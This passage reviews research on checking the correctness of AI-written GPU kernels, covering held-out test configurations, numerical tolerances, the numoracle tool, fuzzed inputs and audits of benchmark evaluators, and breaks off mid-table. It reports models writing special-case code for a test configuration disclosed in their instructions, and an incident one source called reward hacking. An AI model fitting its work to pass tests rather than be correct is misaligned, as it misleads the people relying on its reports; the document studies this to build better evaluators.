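In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up kernels for Apple GPUs. Twelve tasks came from cryptography and ten from Gallego's earlier benchmark of scientific code, *Metal-Sci* (2026). In each round, the model proposed a new kernel, and a program tested its correctness and speed, usually on three configurations. The program kept the kernel only if it was correct and beat the previous best score. After the last round, the program ran the best kernel on one configuration not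 used in the search, such as a new size or a different prime number for the arithmetic.

The search produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the originals. On the held-out configuration, 16 of them (30%) lost that advantage, but most of these kernels still gave correct results:

| Result on the held-out configuration | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Correct and at least 5% faster than the original | 37 |
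| Correct but about as fast as the original | 4 |
| Correct but slower than the original | 10 |
| Wrong result | 2 |

So 2 in 53, or about 4%, lost correctness. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

Both wrong kernels returned bad results without an error message. Gemini's kernel, 36.5 times as fast as the original, had a separate branch for a second prime number. A constant in that branch was slightly wrong, and no test during the search had run the branch. Opus's kernel, 10.6 times as fast, had versions for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent every other size to the 32-dimension version, so it failed when the held-out test used 24. Like AMD's optional test on unseen shapes, these cases support the benchmark builders' view, since one extra configuration was enough to expose each fault.

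The held-out configuration has to be hard to guess. Three of the cryptography tasks accidentally named it in their instructions, and some models wrote special code for it. Gallego repeated the search on all three with and without the disclosure. On one task, the kernel GPT-5.5 wrote with the disclosure ran 2.31 times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration, while the one it wrote without the disclosure ran only 0.68 times as fast. Across all three tasks, though, seven of the nine kernels written with the disclosure were correct and at least 5% faster than the original, compared with eight of nine written without it. Sizes that are not powers of two worked well as hidden tests, because the models had often written special code for powers of two.

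Gallego also calculates how many configurations a test needs if the model can see its results. Suppose the configurations are a random sample of those that matter. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no kernel's average score on the test exceeds its true average by more than

r = B × √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N)

Here B is the range of possible scores, N is the number of configurations and k is the number of bits of feedback the model has received. If each of ten rounds reveals only whether the new kernel was better, k is 10. At 95% confidence, three configurations then give an r of 1.33B, which is larger than the whole range and so guarantees nothing. Reducing r to 0.1B requires about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 if the model sees detailed speed measurements, as it did in this experiment. If the model never sees the test results, a similar calculation gives about 150 configurations.

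These are worst-case figures, and 70% of the gains carried over with only about three test configurations. Still, the figures show why benchmark builders want hidden tests as well as more inputs. Each result the agent sees gives it another chance to fit the kernel to the test.

### Special values and leftover state

The main objection to this view is that more inputs of the same kind may never include one on which the kernel fails. If a kernel fails on a fraction f of the inputs a test might draw, its chance of passing N random tests is (1 − f)ᴺ. A kernel that fails on one input in a thousand passes five tests 99.5% of the time and a hundred tests 90% of the time. Cutting its chance of passing to 5% takes about 3,000 tests.

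Random tests can miss bugs that only rare input values expose. Softmax, for example, raises e to the power of each input. In FP32 the exponential overflows to infinity for inputs above about 88.7, so a numerically stable kernel first subtracts the largest input in the row. A kernel that leaves out the subtraction gives correct answers for moderate inputs and NaN for large ones. Inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution will in practice never reach 88, so this kernel would pass any number of tests that use them.

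Changing the input distribution can help more than adding samples. KernelBench has an optional lognormal distribution, which occasionally produces very large numbers. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, about 60 of the 16.8 million values would exceed 88.7, so a single test would expose the faulty softmax. However, someone has to select that distribution, and it would not help with every special case. For example, a kernel may divide zero by zero when every position in an attention row is masked.

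Testing more shapes and data types does not help much if the fault depends on what ran before. This is the case with the autotuning errors, some of which corrupt only the first call and others only later calls. Finding both kinds requires testing the same input at different points in a sequence of calls.

Benchmark builders can add such tests while keeping the fixed tolerance, and Atrex-Bench already includes corner cases. But a fixed list covers only the cases its builders thought of. The bug search by Zhang and colleagues can be used to look for others, though it relies on a language model to suggest where to look.

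## The view that the tolerance must be calculated for each kernel and input

A fixed tolerance becomes harder to choose as inputs are added to a test, because a correct kernel's rounding error depends on the input. The error grows with the number and size of the terms in a sum, even when the terms cancel and the result stays small. If the tolerance suits inputs with small rounding errors, it fails correct kernels on inputs with large ones, and widening it to pass those kernels makes it too loose for the other inputs. Some researchers conclude that the evaluator should calculate a separate tolerance for each kernel and input.

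### Allowances that accept garbage

Softmax values add up to 1, so they shrink as the row gets longer. In a row of 16,384 entries, they average about 0.00006. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a test on rows of this length with atol and rtol both set to 0.001, about 16 times the average value. An agent had combined a matrix multiplication, dropout and softmax in one HIP kernel for AMD's MI300X. The kernel requested 65,792 bytes of shared memory, the fast memory that a block of threads shares. That was 256 bytes more than the GPU allows, but AMD's software launched the kernel anyway. As a result, it used uninitialised memory and returned garbage. This output passed the test, as would almost any output with values between 0 and 0.001.

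Wafer noticed only because the kernel appeared to be 104 times as fast as PyTorch. At that speed, the matrix multiplication alone would have required about 1.7 quadrillion operations per second, far beyond the GPU's FP32 peak. Wafer calls this reward hacking, but the extra 256 bytes came from two small arrays that the agent apparently forgot to count, which looks more like a mistake.

One KernelBench task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 entries. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) describes an AI-written kernel that split each row into pieces of 1,024 and applied softmax to each piece separately, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. A typical value was off by about 0.001, a tenth of what the BF16 test allowed, and for two days Agarwal and colleagues believed this was their best kernel. They also found that an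 output of all zeros would pass 4 of 60 tasks at the BF16 tolerance and 2 at the FP32 tolerance. They propose dividing the error by the size of the whole output, much as Sun and colleagues did for physics code. This catches the softmax error, but someone still has to choose the limit.

Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, show that the same tolerance lets larger relative errors pass as rows get longer. With atol and rtol at 0.01, a softmax over 64 entries can be wrong by up to 39% and still pass. Over 393,216 entries, it can be wrong by a factor of 2,500. They also planted thousands of small faults in correct kernels and ran KernelBench's test on them. The test missed 8.7% of the arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but 78.6% of the faults that lowered precision. Most of the missed precision faults passed the result through FP16 before storing it.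 KernelBench's current FP32 tolerance is a hundred times tighter than the one in this experiment and would probably catch more of them.

vLLM used a much looser tolerance in a test of its kernels for Mamba2, a type of language model that processes text in chunks and carries a state from one chunk to the next. For most chunk sizes, atol and rtol were both 0.5, so the test accepted zero whenever the correct value lay between −1 and 1. According to Shi, the kernels had a wrong memory offset, which corrupted the output when a sequence with an initial state started partway through a chunk. The developers fixed the offset in 2025 and cut the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01.

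The wide tolerance was probably not the main reason the test missed this fault. The test compared only one output head and channel, and it left out BF16 for batches of mixed sequences. When Shi ran the faulty kernel on inputs that trigger the error, the results fell outside the old test's tolerances in 75 of 80 runs.

Tolerances also tend to loosen over time. Shi searched the history of 11 kernel libraries for changes to test tolerances and estimates that developers loosened them about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One Liger-Kernel test now has an atol of 10,000. In AMD's aiter library, tests of mixture-of-experts kernels use an atol of 100, which a recent proposal would replace with a formula. Some of this loosening is surely justified, because the earlier limit was failing good kernels. But developers have to deal with a limit that is too tight because it makes a test fail,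 while they get no warning about one that is too loose.

### Allowances that reject correct kernels

PyTorch's testing function assert_close has default tolerances that depend on the data type, with an rtol of 0.016 for BF16. Shi applied these defaults to 1,680 runs of correct Liger-Kernel kernels, and 404 of them (24%) failed. The usual cause was a reference less accurate than the kernel. In one case, an element of a gradient for RMS normalisation had these values:

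| Calculation | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit reference | 0.00146491 | – |
| Liger-Kernel, BF16 | 0.00146484 | 0.005% |
| PyTorch, BF16 | 0.0018158 | 24% |

The test compared the kernel with PyTorch's BF16 result. They differed by 0.00035, about nine times the allowance, so the more accurate program failed.

A 64-bit reference solves this particular problem, but the right tolerance still depends on the input. On a nearly constant row, normalisation can divide by a number close to zero, which magnifies earlier rounding errors. Shi compared correct versions of the same BF16 gradient kernel with PyTorch and found that they needed atol and rtol of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs and 0.125, 20 times as much, on nearly constant rows.

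Some references are too numerically unstable to test kernels against. Du and colleagues ran the references for two of KernelBench's full-network tasks in both FP32 and FP64. In each task, the two outputs differed by more than the benchmark's tolerance, in one case by as much as 0.74. A correct FP32 kernel could therefore fail these tasks, and a tolerance wide enough to pass it would also pass kernels with large errors.

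### How much error a sum can have

Numerical analysts have formulas for both the worst-case and the random-rounding estimate of a sum's error. Suppose a kernel adds n terms in a format with unit roundoff u, and let S be the sum of the terms' absolute values. In the worst case,

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ n·u/(1 − n·u) × S

which is close to n·u × S when n·u is small. If each error averages zero whatever the earlier errors were, the total very probably stays below

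λ × √n × u × S

where λ depends on how small a chance of exceeding the limit one will accept.

Take a sum of 10,000 terms in FP32. The worst-case factor n·u is about 0.0006. For a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the limit, λ is about 6.9 and the second factor is about 0.00004, some 15 times smaller. If the terms average 1 in magnitude, S is 10,000, and the limits are the same whether or not the terms cancel:

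| | All terms positive | Terms nearly cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 10,000 | 1 |
| Worst-case limit | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Limit for random rounding | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Allowed by atol = rtol = 0.01 | 100 | 0.02 |

The fixed tolerance is more than 200 times the random-rounding limit in one case and a twentieth of it in the other. A correct kernel's error is usually well below either limit, because the limits have to cover every order of addition. But a kernel that adds all the positive terms first builds up a large running total, loses more digits, and can differ from the exact sum by more than 0.02. Du and colleagues saw a correct kernel fail this way on sums of 4,096 terms with mixed signs after they multiplied the inputs by 300. Far larger inputs caused no failures when all the terms had the same sign.

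### How numoracle calculates its limits

A real kernel combines addition with other steps, and may sum squares, take a square root, divide, round to BF16, multiply by a weight and round again. In October 2026 Shi described numoracle, a tool that carries error limits through all of these steps. The tester writes a reference program, much like a PyTorch one, and adds the precision plan, which is the list of permitted roundings from Shi's definition of correctness.

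numoracle then runs the reference on the same input as the kernel, in 64-bit arithmetic, and keeps an error limit beside every value. Suppose a kernel rounds a normalised value of 1.5 to BF16, multiplies it by a weight of 2 and stores the result in BF16:

1. The first rounding can cause an error of up to 0.004 × 1.5, or about 0.006.
2. Multiplying by 2 doubles this to about 0.012.
3. Storing the result, 3, can add another 0.004 × 3, or about 0.012.

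The kernel may therefore return any value within about 0.023 of 3. If the result were a thousand times smaller, the same steps would allow an error a thousand times smaller, but a fixed atol would not change.

Adding up the largest possible errors over many steps would make the limits needlessly wide. numoracle instead combines independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the √n in the formula. This method is invalid for errors with a common source. In the earlier example of 4,096 ones multiplied by a rounded scale, the actual error is 8. Treating the 4,096 errors as independent would set the limit at 1.42, and a correct kernel would fail every time. numoracle records that all the errors come from one rounding and sets the limit at 17.1.

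numoracle also checks the final rounding separately, by working out which BF16 numbers a correct kernel could have stored and rejecting any others. If the exact result is 1.904, the neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 1.898 and 1.906, and a correct kernel should store 1.906. A faulty kernel that cuts off the extra digits stores 1.898. Its error of 0.0056 would pass an ordinary tolerance check, because BF16's unit roundoff allows an error of 0.0074 at this size.

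### How well the calculated limits work

Shi tested numoracle on 13 Triton operations from Liger-Kernel, vLLM and Unsloth, a library for training language models. On each of two NVIDIA GPUs, it accepted all 33,960 runs of correct kernels. Of these, 3,960 used the libraries' own kernels and 30,000 used harmless variants, for example with other block sizes. Shi also planted 124 faults that changed the output, such as an extra rounding or a mask shifted by one position, and counted a fault as caught only if the correct kernel passed on the same input:

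| Check | Correct Liger runs rejected | Correct vLLM runs rejected | Faults caught, of 124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 0 of 1,680 | 0 of 480 | 116 |
| AMD's proposed formula | 56 of 1,680 | 465 of 480 | 83 |
| Each library's own tolerances | 58 of 1,280 | 125 of 400 | 77 |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 3 of 1,680 | 203 of 480 | 76 |
| PyTorch's defaults | 404 of 1,680 | 480 of 480 | 59 |

The comparison somewhat favours numoracle. Numoracle used a 64-bit reference, while the other checks used PyTorch in the kernel's own format, as library tests usually do. Eleven of the 53 Liger faults were stores that cut off digits. Numoracle has a special check for these and caught all 11, while none of the other checks caught more than three. On the remaining 42 Liger faults, numoracle caught 39 and PyTorch's defaults caught at least 37, so the clearest difference there is how many correct runs each rejects.

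A fixed tolerance can be as good as a calculated one for inputs like those used to tune it. Shi chose the best fixed tolerance for each operation and format with full knowledge of the correct runs and the faults. These tolerances caught 52 of the 53 Liger faults, two more than numoracle, without rejecting a correct run. On nearly constant rows, however, they rejected 70% of correct runs, while numoracle still rejected none. Shi also tried 400 tuned settings chosen without that knowledge of the runs and faults. Of the settings that falsely rejected at most 1% of runs in every group of Liger inputs, none caught more than 31 of the 53 faults. Calculating the tolerance helps when the inputs change, as they do when an evaluator adds corner cases or a kernel goes into production.

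To test numoracle without planted faults, Shi ran it on seven Liger-Kernel and Unsloth kernels, each from before and after a bug fix. It detected six of the seven faults and rejected none of the corrected versions. It also found the vLLM offset error in all 120 runs. One Liger fault kept an intermediate result in the input's low-precision format. numoracle caught it on 128 of 200 inputs, while a tolerance tuned beforehand against PyTorch caught it on one input and rejected the corrected kernel on 101.

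These experiments do not include kernels written by AI agents, and the main ones cover only FP32, FP16 and BF16. For FP8 and 4-bit matrix multiplications, Shi emulated correct kernels on a CPU, and their largest errors were typically only about a quarter of the calculated limit. Faults that add less error than the remaining gap could go unnoticed in these formats, where agents' kernels have failed most often.

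### Simpler formulas and fitted allowances

An evaluator can adapt its tolerance without following every rounding. *HPCAgent-Bench* starts with a fixed atol and rtol for each format and raises atol, if necessary, to

ε × √ℓ × (largest absolute value in the reference output)

where ℓ is the number of terms in each sum and ε, the machine epsilon, is twice the unit roundoff. For FP32 sums of 4,096 terms with a largest output of 300, atol rises to about 0.0023. KernelGenBench's rule gives 0.41 for the same sums and so accepts a kernel that first rounds its FP32 inputs to FP16. The lower limit would reject that kernel on outputs near zero.

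The formula needs only the output and the length of the sum, so nobody has to write a precision plan. It is less reliable when terms nearly cancel, because the rounding error depends on their size, which then can't be inferred from the output. The benchmark's designers found that cancellation made correct and wrong outputs impossible to separate on some of their original inputs, so they had to change the inputs as well. When rounding alone could exceed the relative tolerance, the evaluator marks the case as ungradeable instead of failing the kernel. In FP32, that would take a sum of about 70 million terms.

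A second check catches errors that are small everywhere but add up, by requiring the relative error over the whole output to stay within rtol. To test this, the designers corrupted the 64-bit output of each kernel in 17 ways. For scientific kernels, the elementwise tolerance accepted up to 7.0% of the wrong outputs, and adding the whole-output check reduced this to at most 3.2%. Correct and wrong outputs are much easier to separate in 64-bit arithmetic than in BF16, so these rates are probably lower than an evaluator would get for typical machine-learning kernels.

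Another approach is to measure the errors of correct kernels instead of deriving them. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, runs a correct kernel many times and records the largest error in each run. For each operation and data type, the method sets atol to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. For an FP16 attention kernel, this reduced atol from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. Across seven faulty kernels, the fitted tolerances caught 82.4% of 2,467 test cases, up from 73.2% with the hand-picked tolerances. They also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct cases, while the hand-picked tolerances rejected none.

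When Shi tried this method on other kernels, it did much worse. Allowances fitted on one set of inputs rejected 31–41% of later correct runs, and at least 90% of those on nearly constant rows. Sarkar had fitted and tested the allowances on the same runs, which helps explain the difference. When Shi did the same, the share of correct runs rejected fell to between 2.2% and 4.6%, closer to Sarkar's 1.1%. The allowances seem to fit the inputs used to calculate them quite well but transfer poorly to new ones.

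Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, object that a fitted allowance requires kernels already known to be correct, which an evaluator may not have for a new operation. They instead use a derived limit of about 4 × ε × √N × scale, which has almost the same form as the rule in *HPCAgent-Bench*.

### What the calculation depends on

Calculating limits with numoracle takes little computing time. On the newer of the two GPUs, preparing the reference and checking a Liger kernel took about 21 milliseconds, compared with the 90 seconds an agent might spend on each candidate. Deciding where a kernel may round takes more effort. The Liger references are 10 to 29 lines long, but the one for Mamba2 needs 145 with its helper functions. Correct kernels fail if the plan is too strict, as happened during development when a plan treated a product as FP32 although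 the kernel calculated it in BF16. A plan that is too permissive lets faults pass, so an agent that wrote its own plan could allow the errors from its own shortcuts.

Sometimes the right plan is a matter of opinion. The one past fault that numoracle did not flag was in GEGLU, a Liger activation kernel. The old version was more accurate than the widely used Hugging Face implementation, and the developers added a rounding step to match Hugging Face's output. Whether the old kernel was wrong depends on whether the aim is accuracy or reproducing those numbers. The same difficulty arises with AMD's HIP kernels, which failed the central test with "numerically acceptable" results, a phrase that a written plan would have defined.

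numoracle's guarantee also depends on a model of rounding in which errors average zero. Under that model, the chance of rejecting a correct kernel is at most one in a million. A real kernel usually repeats its errors exactly, so repeating the test can't measure this probability. The zero-average assumption fails for tensors full of identical values, whose errors are all in the same direction. numoracle has a mode that uses worst-case limits instead. That mode detected 89.7% of the faulty Liger runs, compared with 93.4% under the rounding model, but in emulation its limits for FP8 and 4-bit matrix multiplications were more than twice as wide.

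Hardware can also break the assumption. NVIDIA's tensor cores cut off digits, so numoracle measures each GPU's behaviour beforehand and assumes the full worst-case error for those sums. It gives no verdict when it cannot rule out an overflow. In tests with unusual inputs, this happened in 634 of about 17,000 runs of correct kernels. All 634 involved FP16 activation functions with outputs near the format's maximum.

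Even a perfectly calculated tolerance cannot reject a faulty kernel whose output a correct one could also have produced. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes 82 real bugs in kernel libraries, six of which caused errors smaller than the tolerance that correct kernels need. One was in an instance-normalisation kernel from the FlagGems library. Normalisation adds a small constant, usually 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The kernel should later have subtracted this constant, but it added it a second time. With a variance of 1, the result is off by 0.002%, which is lost in BF16 rounding. Comparing outputs can still detect the bug when the variance is itself about 0.00001, because the kernel then uses a value three times too large. Vu and Tan's statement that comparing outputs cannot detect such a bug is therefore true only for typical inputs. Shi planted three similar faults,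 which numoracle missed on ordinary inputs but caught on nearly constant rows.

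## The view that kernels need harder inputs and checks without a tolerance

Some faults don't involve distance from the reference, so no tolerance, fixed or calculated, can describe them. Other faults would exceed any sensible tolerance, but only on inputs that ordinary tests never use. Researchers concerned about these faults want evaluators to try harder inputs and add exact checks, which don't require agreement on a threshold.

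### Faults that are not a distance

If the reference returns NaN and the kernel returns 0, their difference is NaN, which doesn't measure the kernel's error. By default, torch.allclose counts any NaN as a mismatch, so it would also fail a kernel that correctly returned NaN. An evaluator has to check that the kernel's output has NaNs and infinities exactly where the reference output has them. It also needs inputs that produce these values, which ordinary random numbers seldom do.

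A harmless-looking line of code can make a kernel lose a NaN. PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN when its input is NaN. But the usual GPU max function ignores a NaN and returns the other number, so a ReLU written as max(x, 0) returns 0.

A kernel whose answers vary from run to run can also pass a tolerance test every time. If the correct value is 1 and the kernel returns 1.004 on one run and 0.996 on the next, both results are within a tolerance of 0.01. To detect the variation, a test must compare the runs with each other.

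Reused memory causes another fault of this kind. If a kernel for matrix multiplication returns its result in the same memory each time, a second call overwrites the first result, even if the program still needs it. A test that checks each output before making the next call misses this fault. Shah and Shrestha found an AI-written matrix multiplication that did this, and they attribute its recorded speedup of 4.04 to the reuse.

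A kernel can return the right output but corrupt its input. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written replacement for ReLU that set the negative numbers in the caller's data to zero. On one large input, it changed half of the 1.6 billion values. A test cannot detect this error if it uses only positive inputs or checks only the output.

Other faults, like some autotuning errors, appear only on later calls. In a companion study by the same team, *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a kernel called exp_sqrt was accurate on its first call. But on the second and third calls, three-quarters of its values were outside the tolerance, with relative errors of up to 17.8.

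### Inputs that hide a fault

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) gives an example of a large error that ordinary inputs conceal. An AI-written kernel was supposed to add up 64 partial results, but it stopped its loop one step early and added only half of them. The next operation was GELU, which returns nearly zero for large negative numbers. With the benchmark's usual random inputs, even half the sum was around −4 to −10, so the correct and faulty programs both returned nearly zero. Across 400,000 simulated outputs, they never differed by more than 0.0005, far below the tolerance of 0.01. Sufficiently positive inputs would have exposed the error.

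More random inputs of the same kind do not help in such cases. Du and colleagues point out that KernelBench's original inputs often lie between 0 and 1, so a kernel that leaves out a ReLU gives the right answer every time. Li and colleagues measured the effect on 838 AI-written CUDA kernels from three public collections:

| Test inputs | Kernels that failed, of 838 |
|---|---|
| 5 ordinary random inputs | 177 |
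| 32 ordinary random inputs | 179 |
| 32 inputs from eight different distributions | 289 |
| 32 inputs with zeros, extreme magnitudes and unusual edge values | 309 |

These failures include crashes and kernels that did not load, so not all of them are silent errors. But adding 27 ordinary inputs exposed only two more kernels, while changing the kind of input exposed more than a hundred.

### Sarkar's tests with varied inputs

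In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (June 2026), Sarkar tested 24 kernels by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer varied the input sizes and used both FP32 and FP16, and the evaluator compared each output with an FP64 reference rounded to the kernel's format. The evaluator rejected all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. The verdicts on these kernels and one additional pair were the same on five GPU models.

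One of the faults depends on input size. A Triton softmax loads each row into a block and must fill any leftover positions with −∞, because e^−∞ is 0 and adds nothing to the total. The faulty kernel filled them with 0, and e⁰ is 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, every result should be 1/3, but the padding makes it 1/4. A row of 256 fills its block exactly, so its results are correct. The kernel passed all ten tests at ordinary sizes but failed six out of ten at awkward ones.

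The sample is small, and Sarkar wrote the faults by hand to imitate mistakes that language models are known to make, so the study cannot show how often agents make them. It is also weak evidence that ordinary tests miss such faults. Sarkar reports that a conventional test passed all nine faulty kernels, but one of them left out a factor of 0.5 in GELU, which doubles every output. When Li and colleagues adapted the kernels to their own set-up, a test with five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01 rejected every faulty one.

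A follow-up, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026), compares different ways of choosing inputs. Sarkar ran each of ten faulty and 16 correct kernels eight times with each method. The table shows five of the seven:

| Inputs | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sizes: 128, 256 and 512 | 64% | 0% |
| Mixture of ordinary and awkward sizes | 71% | 0% |
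| Awkward sizes: 1, 3 and 7 | 78% | 0% |
| 5% of values replaced by NaN, infinity or zero | 94% | 73% |
| Extreme values, including NaN and infinity | 99% | 94% |

The false alarms in the last two rows came mainly from the evaluator, so they are weaker evidence against harsh inputs than they appear. The evaluator failed any kernel that returned NaN, even when the reference returned NaN in the same position. Comparing NaN positions would avoid this. Until the evaluator does that, Sarkar recommends using awkward sizes to decide whether a kernel passes and reserving extreme values for kernels that a person will examine.

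Large finite inputs can also cause false rejections when terms cancel. Du and colleagues rebuilt a fuzzer from Sarkar's description, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Their version drew magnitudes across six powers of ten. The default inputs in Sarkar's follow-up lie between −10 and 10, so his original fuzzer may well do better. KernelMutate's full set of tests also flagged seven of Sarkar's 16 correct kernels, all on inputs close to the largest number FP32 can hold.

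Inputs aimed at a likely fault work better than inputs that are merely extreme. KernelBench's five random inputs caught 83.1% of the 7,384 detectable faults that Du and colleagues planted. Two inputs per task, usually a random one and one chosen to expose the remaining faults, caught 98.0%. Inputs chosen using half of the faults still caught 94.8% of the other half.

A language model can help write such inputs. When told only that the tests might overlook subtle bugs, a model wrote inputs that caught 42.9% of 1,154 faults that the ordinary test had missed. With a list of fault types and safe magnitudes, it caught 61.0%. Showing it examples of the faulty code was less effective than giving it the list, catching 57.3%, apparently because it concentrated too much on those examples.

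### Twelve checks on kernels that had already passed

In August 2026, Shah and Shrestha applied this approach to a much larger set of AI-written kernels. They based their verifier on *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026), which sorts a kernel's requirements into twelve classes that cover matters such as precision, order of addition and exceptional values. The kernels came from Dr. Kernel, a public collection of Triton code meant to replace PyTorch modules. Shah and Shrestha kept 2,638 kernels that the collection's own pipeline had accepted, treating a recorded speedup as the sign of acceptance.

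The percentages below are shares of the kernels to which each check applied:

| Check | Kernels that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NaNs and infinities match the reference | 868 | 34.2% |
| Values correct on varied and extreme inputs | 608 | 23.6% |
| Correct at other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Running total kept in FP32 for FP16 inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Change from reordering a sum within a calculated limit | 351 | 13.7% |
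| Correct in FP32, FP16 and BF16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Subnormals (numbers extremely close to zero) handled as in the reference | 238 | 9.3% |
| Correct on a sum designed to expose a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| Identical output on five repeated runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| Gradients correct | Not applicable | – |
| Compiled kernel fits the hardware's limits | Not applicable | – |

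In all, 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one check, and 39.5% (1,043 kernels) failed in a way that involves no tolerance. Shah and Shrestha lead with the second figure because a looser threshold would not change it.

The 39.5% figure depends heavily on the NaN check. Without that check, it falls to 8.7%, or 229 kernels. Of these, 126 gave different outputs on repeated runs and 25 reused memory between calls. The other 78 caused a GPU error or did not run, which a user would notice. Silent faults that involve neither a tolerance nor a NaN therefore affected 151 kernels, or 5.7%.

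Even some of those 151 may be acceptable. A kernel that uses atomic additions can produce output that varies in the last digits and still be correct by Shi's definition. Shah and Shrestha count it as wrong, which is reasonable if a team needs to reproduce a training run exactly, but many users do not need this.

The 62.1% figure depends less on the NaN check and falls to 42.9% without it. But this wider figure includes failures that depend on a tolerance, and failures on shapes and data types that the kernel's task may never have specified.

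To check whether their verifier was too strict, Shah and Shrestha ran it on seven kernels of their own. All seven passed, although they had used six of them to set the tolerances. They also examined by hand 31 kernels that passed KernelBench's test but failed theirs. They judged 16 to be plainly broken and eight to be wrong only under a strict enough tolerance, and they set aside the other seven as out of scope. The verifier therefore finds real faults that KernelBench's test misses, but a rejection doesn't prove that a kernel is faulty.

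KernelBench's original test accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted. Tightening the FP32 tolerance to 0.0001 reduced the 1,487 to 1,263, so most of the disagreement comes from properties that the original test does not check.

### Whether a kernel has to handle NaN

Shah and Shrestha concede that the person or agent who wrote a kernel may never have meant it to handle NaNs and infinities, but they argue that each kernel is presented as a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module. If that module passes on a NaN and the kernel turns it into an ordinary number, the program behaves differently, even if someone prefers the new behaviour.

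They also argue on practical grounds that a NaN in a training run usually means something went wrong earlier, so a kernel that replaces it with a plausible number hides the warning. While they were training a 1.1-billion-parameter model with one of their own kernels, a NaN appeared near step 250. They traced it to a decay factor that had drifted above 1 and made the model's internal state grow without limit. If the kernel had replaced the NaN with a finite number, training would have continued on corrupted data.

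Shah and Shrestha's treatment of subnormals is harder to reconcile with this reply. Many production kernels deliberately round subnormals to zero for speed. Because a reader could call that a convention, they exclude subnormals from the 39.5%, which would otherwise be 43.7%. But a kernel that rounds subnormals to zero also differs from the PyTorch module it replaces. If a convention excuses that difference, an agent's client could reasonably agree to excuse the other.

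The NaN check is a sound test of whether a kernel can safely replace a PyTorch module in training, but it is a misleading measure of wrong arithmetic because many of the 868 kernels may be accurate on every finite input. NaN failures may also be less common elsewhere. Shah and Shrestha audited 213 CUDA kernels from another collection, and every one failed at least one check, mostly because the kernels supported only FP32. Excluding precision failures, 43 kernels still failed, mostly at new shapes, and none of those failures involved NaN.

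The simplest remedy is to state the requirement in the task description. An agent told that its kernel must preserve NaNs can test for that as easily as the evaluator can.

### Kernels that refuse a data type

Li and colleagues faced the same question about data types. Of their 838 kernels, 548 passed five random FP32 inputs, this time with a tolerance of 0.0001. They then gave these 548 a much wider range of tests:

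| Result of the further tests | Kernels | Share of 548 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in FP32 | 136 | 24.8% |
| Failed only in FP16 or BF16 | 362 | 66.1% |
| Flagged only by other testing tools | 12 | 2.2% |
| No fault found | 38 | 6.9% |

Li and colleagues warn against reading this result to mean that 93% of accepted kernels are faulty. Of the 362 kernels in the second row, only three ran and returned something wrong. The other 359 did not run on 16-bit inputs at all. One ReLU kernel, for example, agreed with the reference on all 48 FP32 inputs, then stopped with an error because it required 32-bit numbers. A user would see that error at once. Most of the 362 also came from a collection whose published evaluation used only FP32, so they were probably never meant to support other formats.

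The 136 FP32 failures are more relevant to silent errors. In 95 of them, the only problem was a finite value outside the tolerance. Another 30 differed from the reference only in where NaNs or infinities appeared, and 11 had both problems.

Some of these failures are also debatable. One AI-written program divides numbers by the square root of the sum of their squares, first adding 0.000000000001 to avoid dividing by zero. The reference adds nothing, so it returns infinities when the input values are extremely small. The AI-written program does not, and it fails the test because the outputs differ, though many programmers would consider its version safer. The input array was also so large that the program fell back on PyTorch's own code, and the custom kernel never ran.

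A passing test can also be uninformative if the kernel never runs. Li and colleagues describe a program for MobileNet, an image-recognition network, that contained a custom kernel but never called it, using only PyTorch instead. The program passed 24 tests. When they connected the kernel, its output had the wrong shape because it lacked the dimension that separates one image from the next. Confirming that the kernel ran is another useful check that needs no tolerance.

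### Testing the evaluators

The studies so far judge kernels. In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested the evaluators instead. They ran six evaluators on 716 kernels, including some they had built to break the rules, and compared the verdicts with their own audit. The audit checked each kernel's output, whether it did its own computation and whether its timing was genuine. It reached a decision on 569 kernels.

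The audit rejected 51.7–66.9% of the kernels that an evaluator had accepted, depending on the evaluator. Most of these rejections were not for numerical errors. The audit required each kernel to do its main computation itself, so it rejected a kernel that called NVIDIA's library for a matrix multiplication even if the output was correct. Li and colleagues imposed this rule for their study, and the original tasks did not always include it.

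Their results for wrong outputs are more useful here. The middle column covers accepted kernels from the two largest collections, and the last covers all 172 kernels that passed the audit:

| Evaluator | Tolerance (atol and rtol) | Accepted kernels with wrong output | Good kernels rejected, of 172 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGYM | 0.01 | 9.1% | 9 |
| DeepReinforce | 0.01 | 10.1% | 11 |
| MusaCoder | 0.01 | 8.7% | 14 |
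| CUDA-Agent | 0.01 | 8.4% | 15 |
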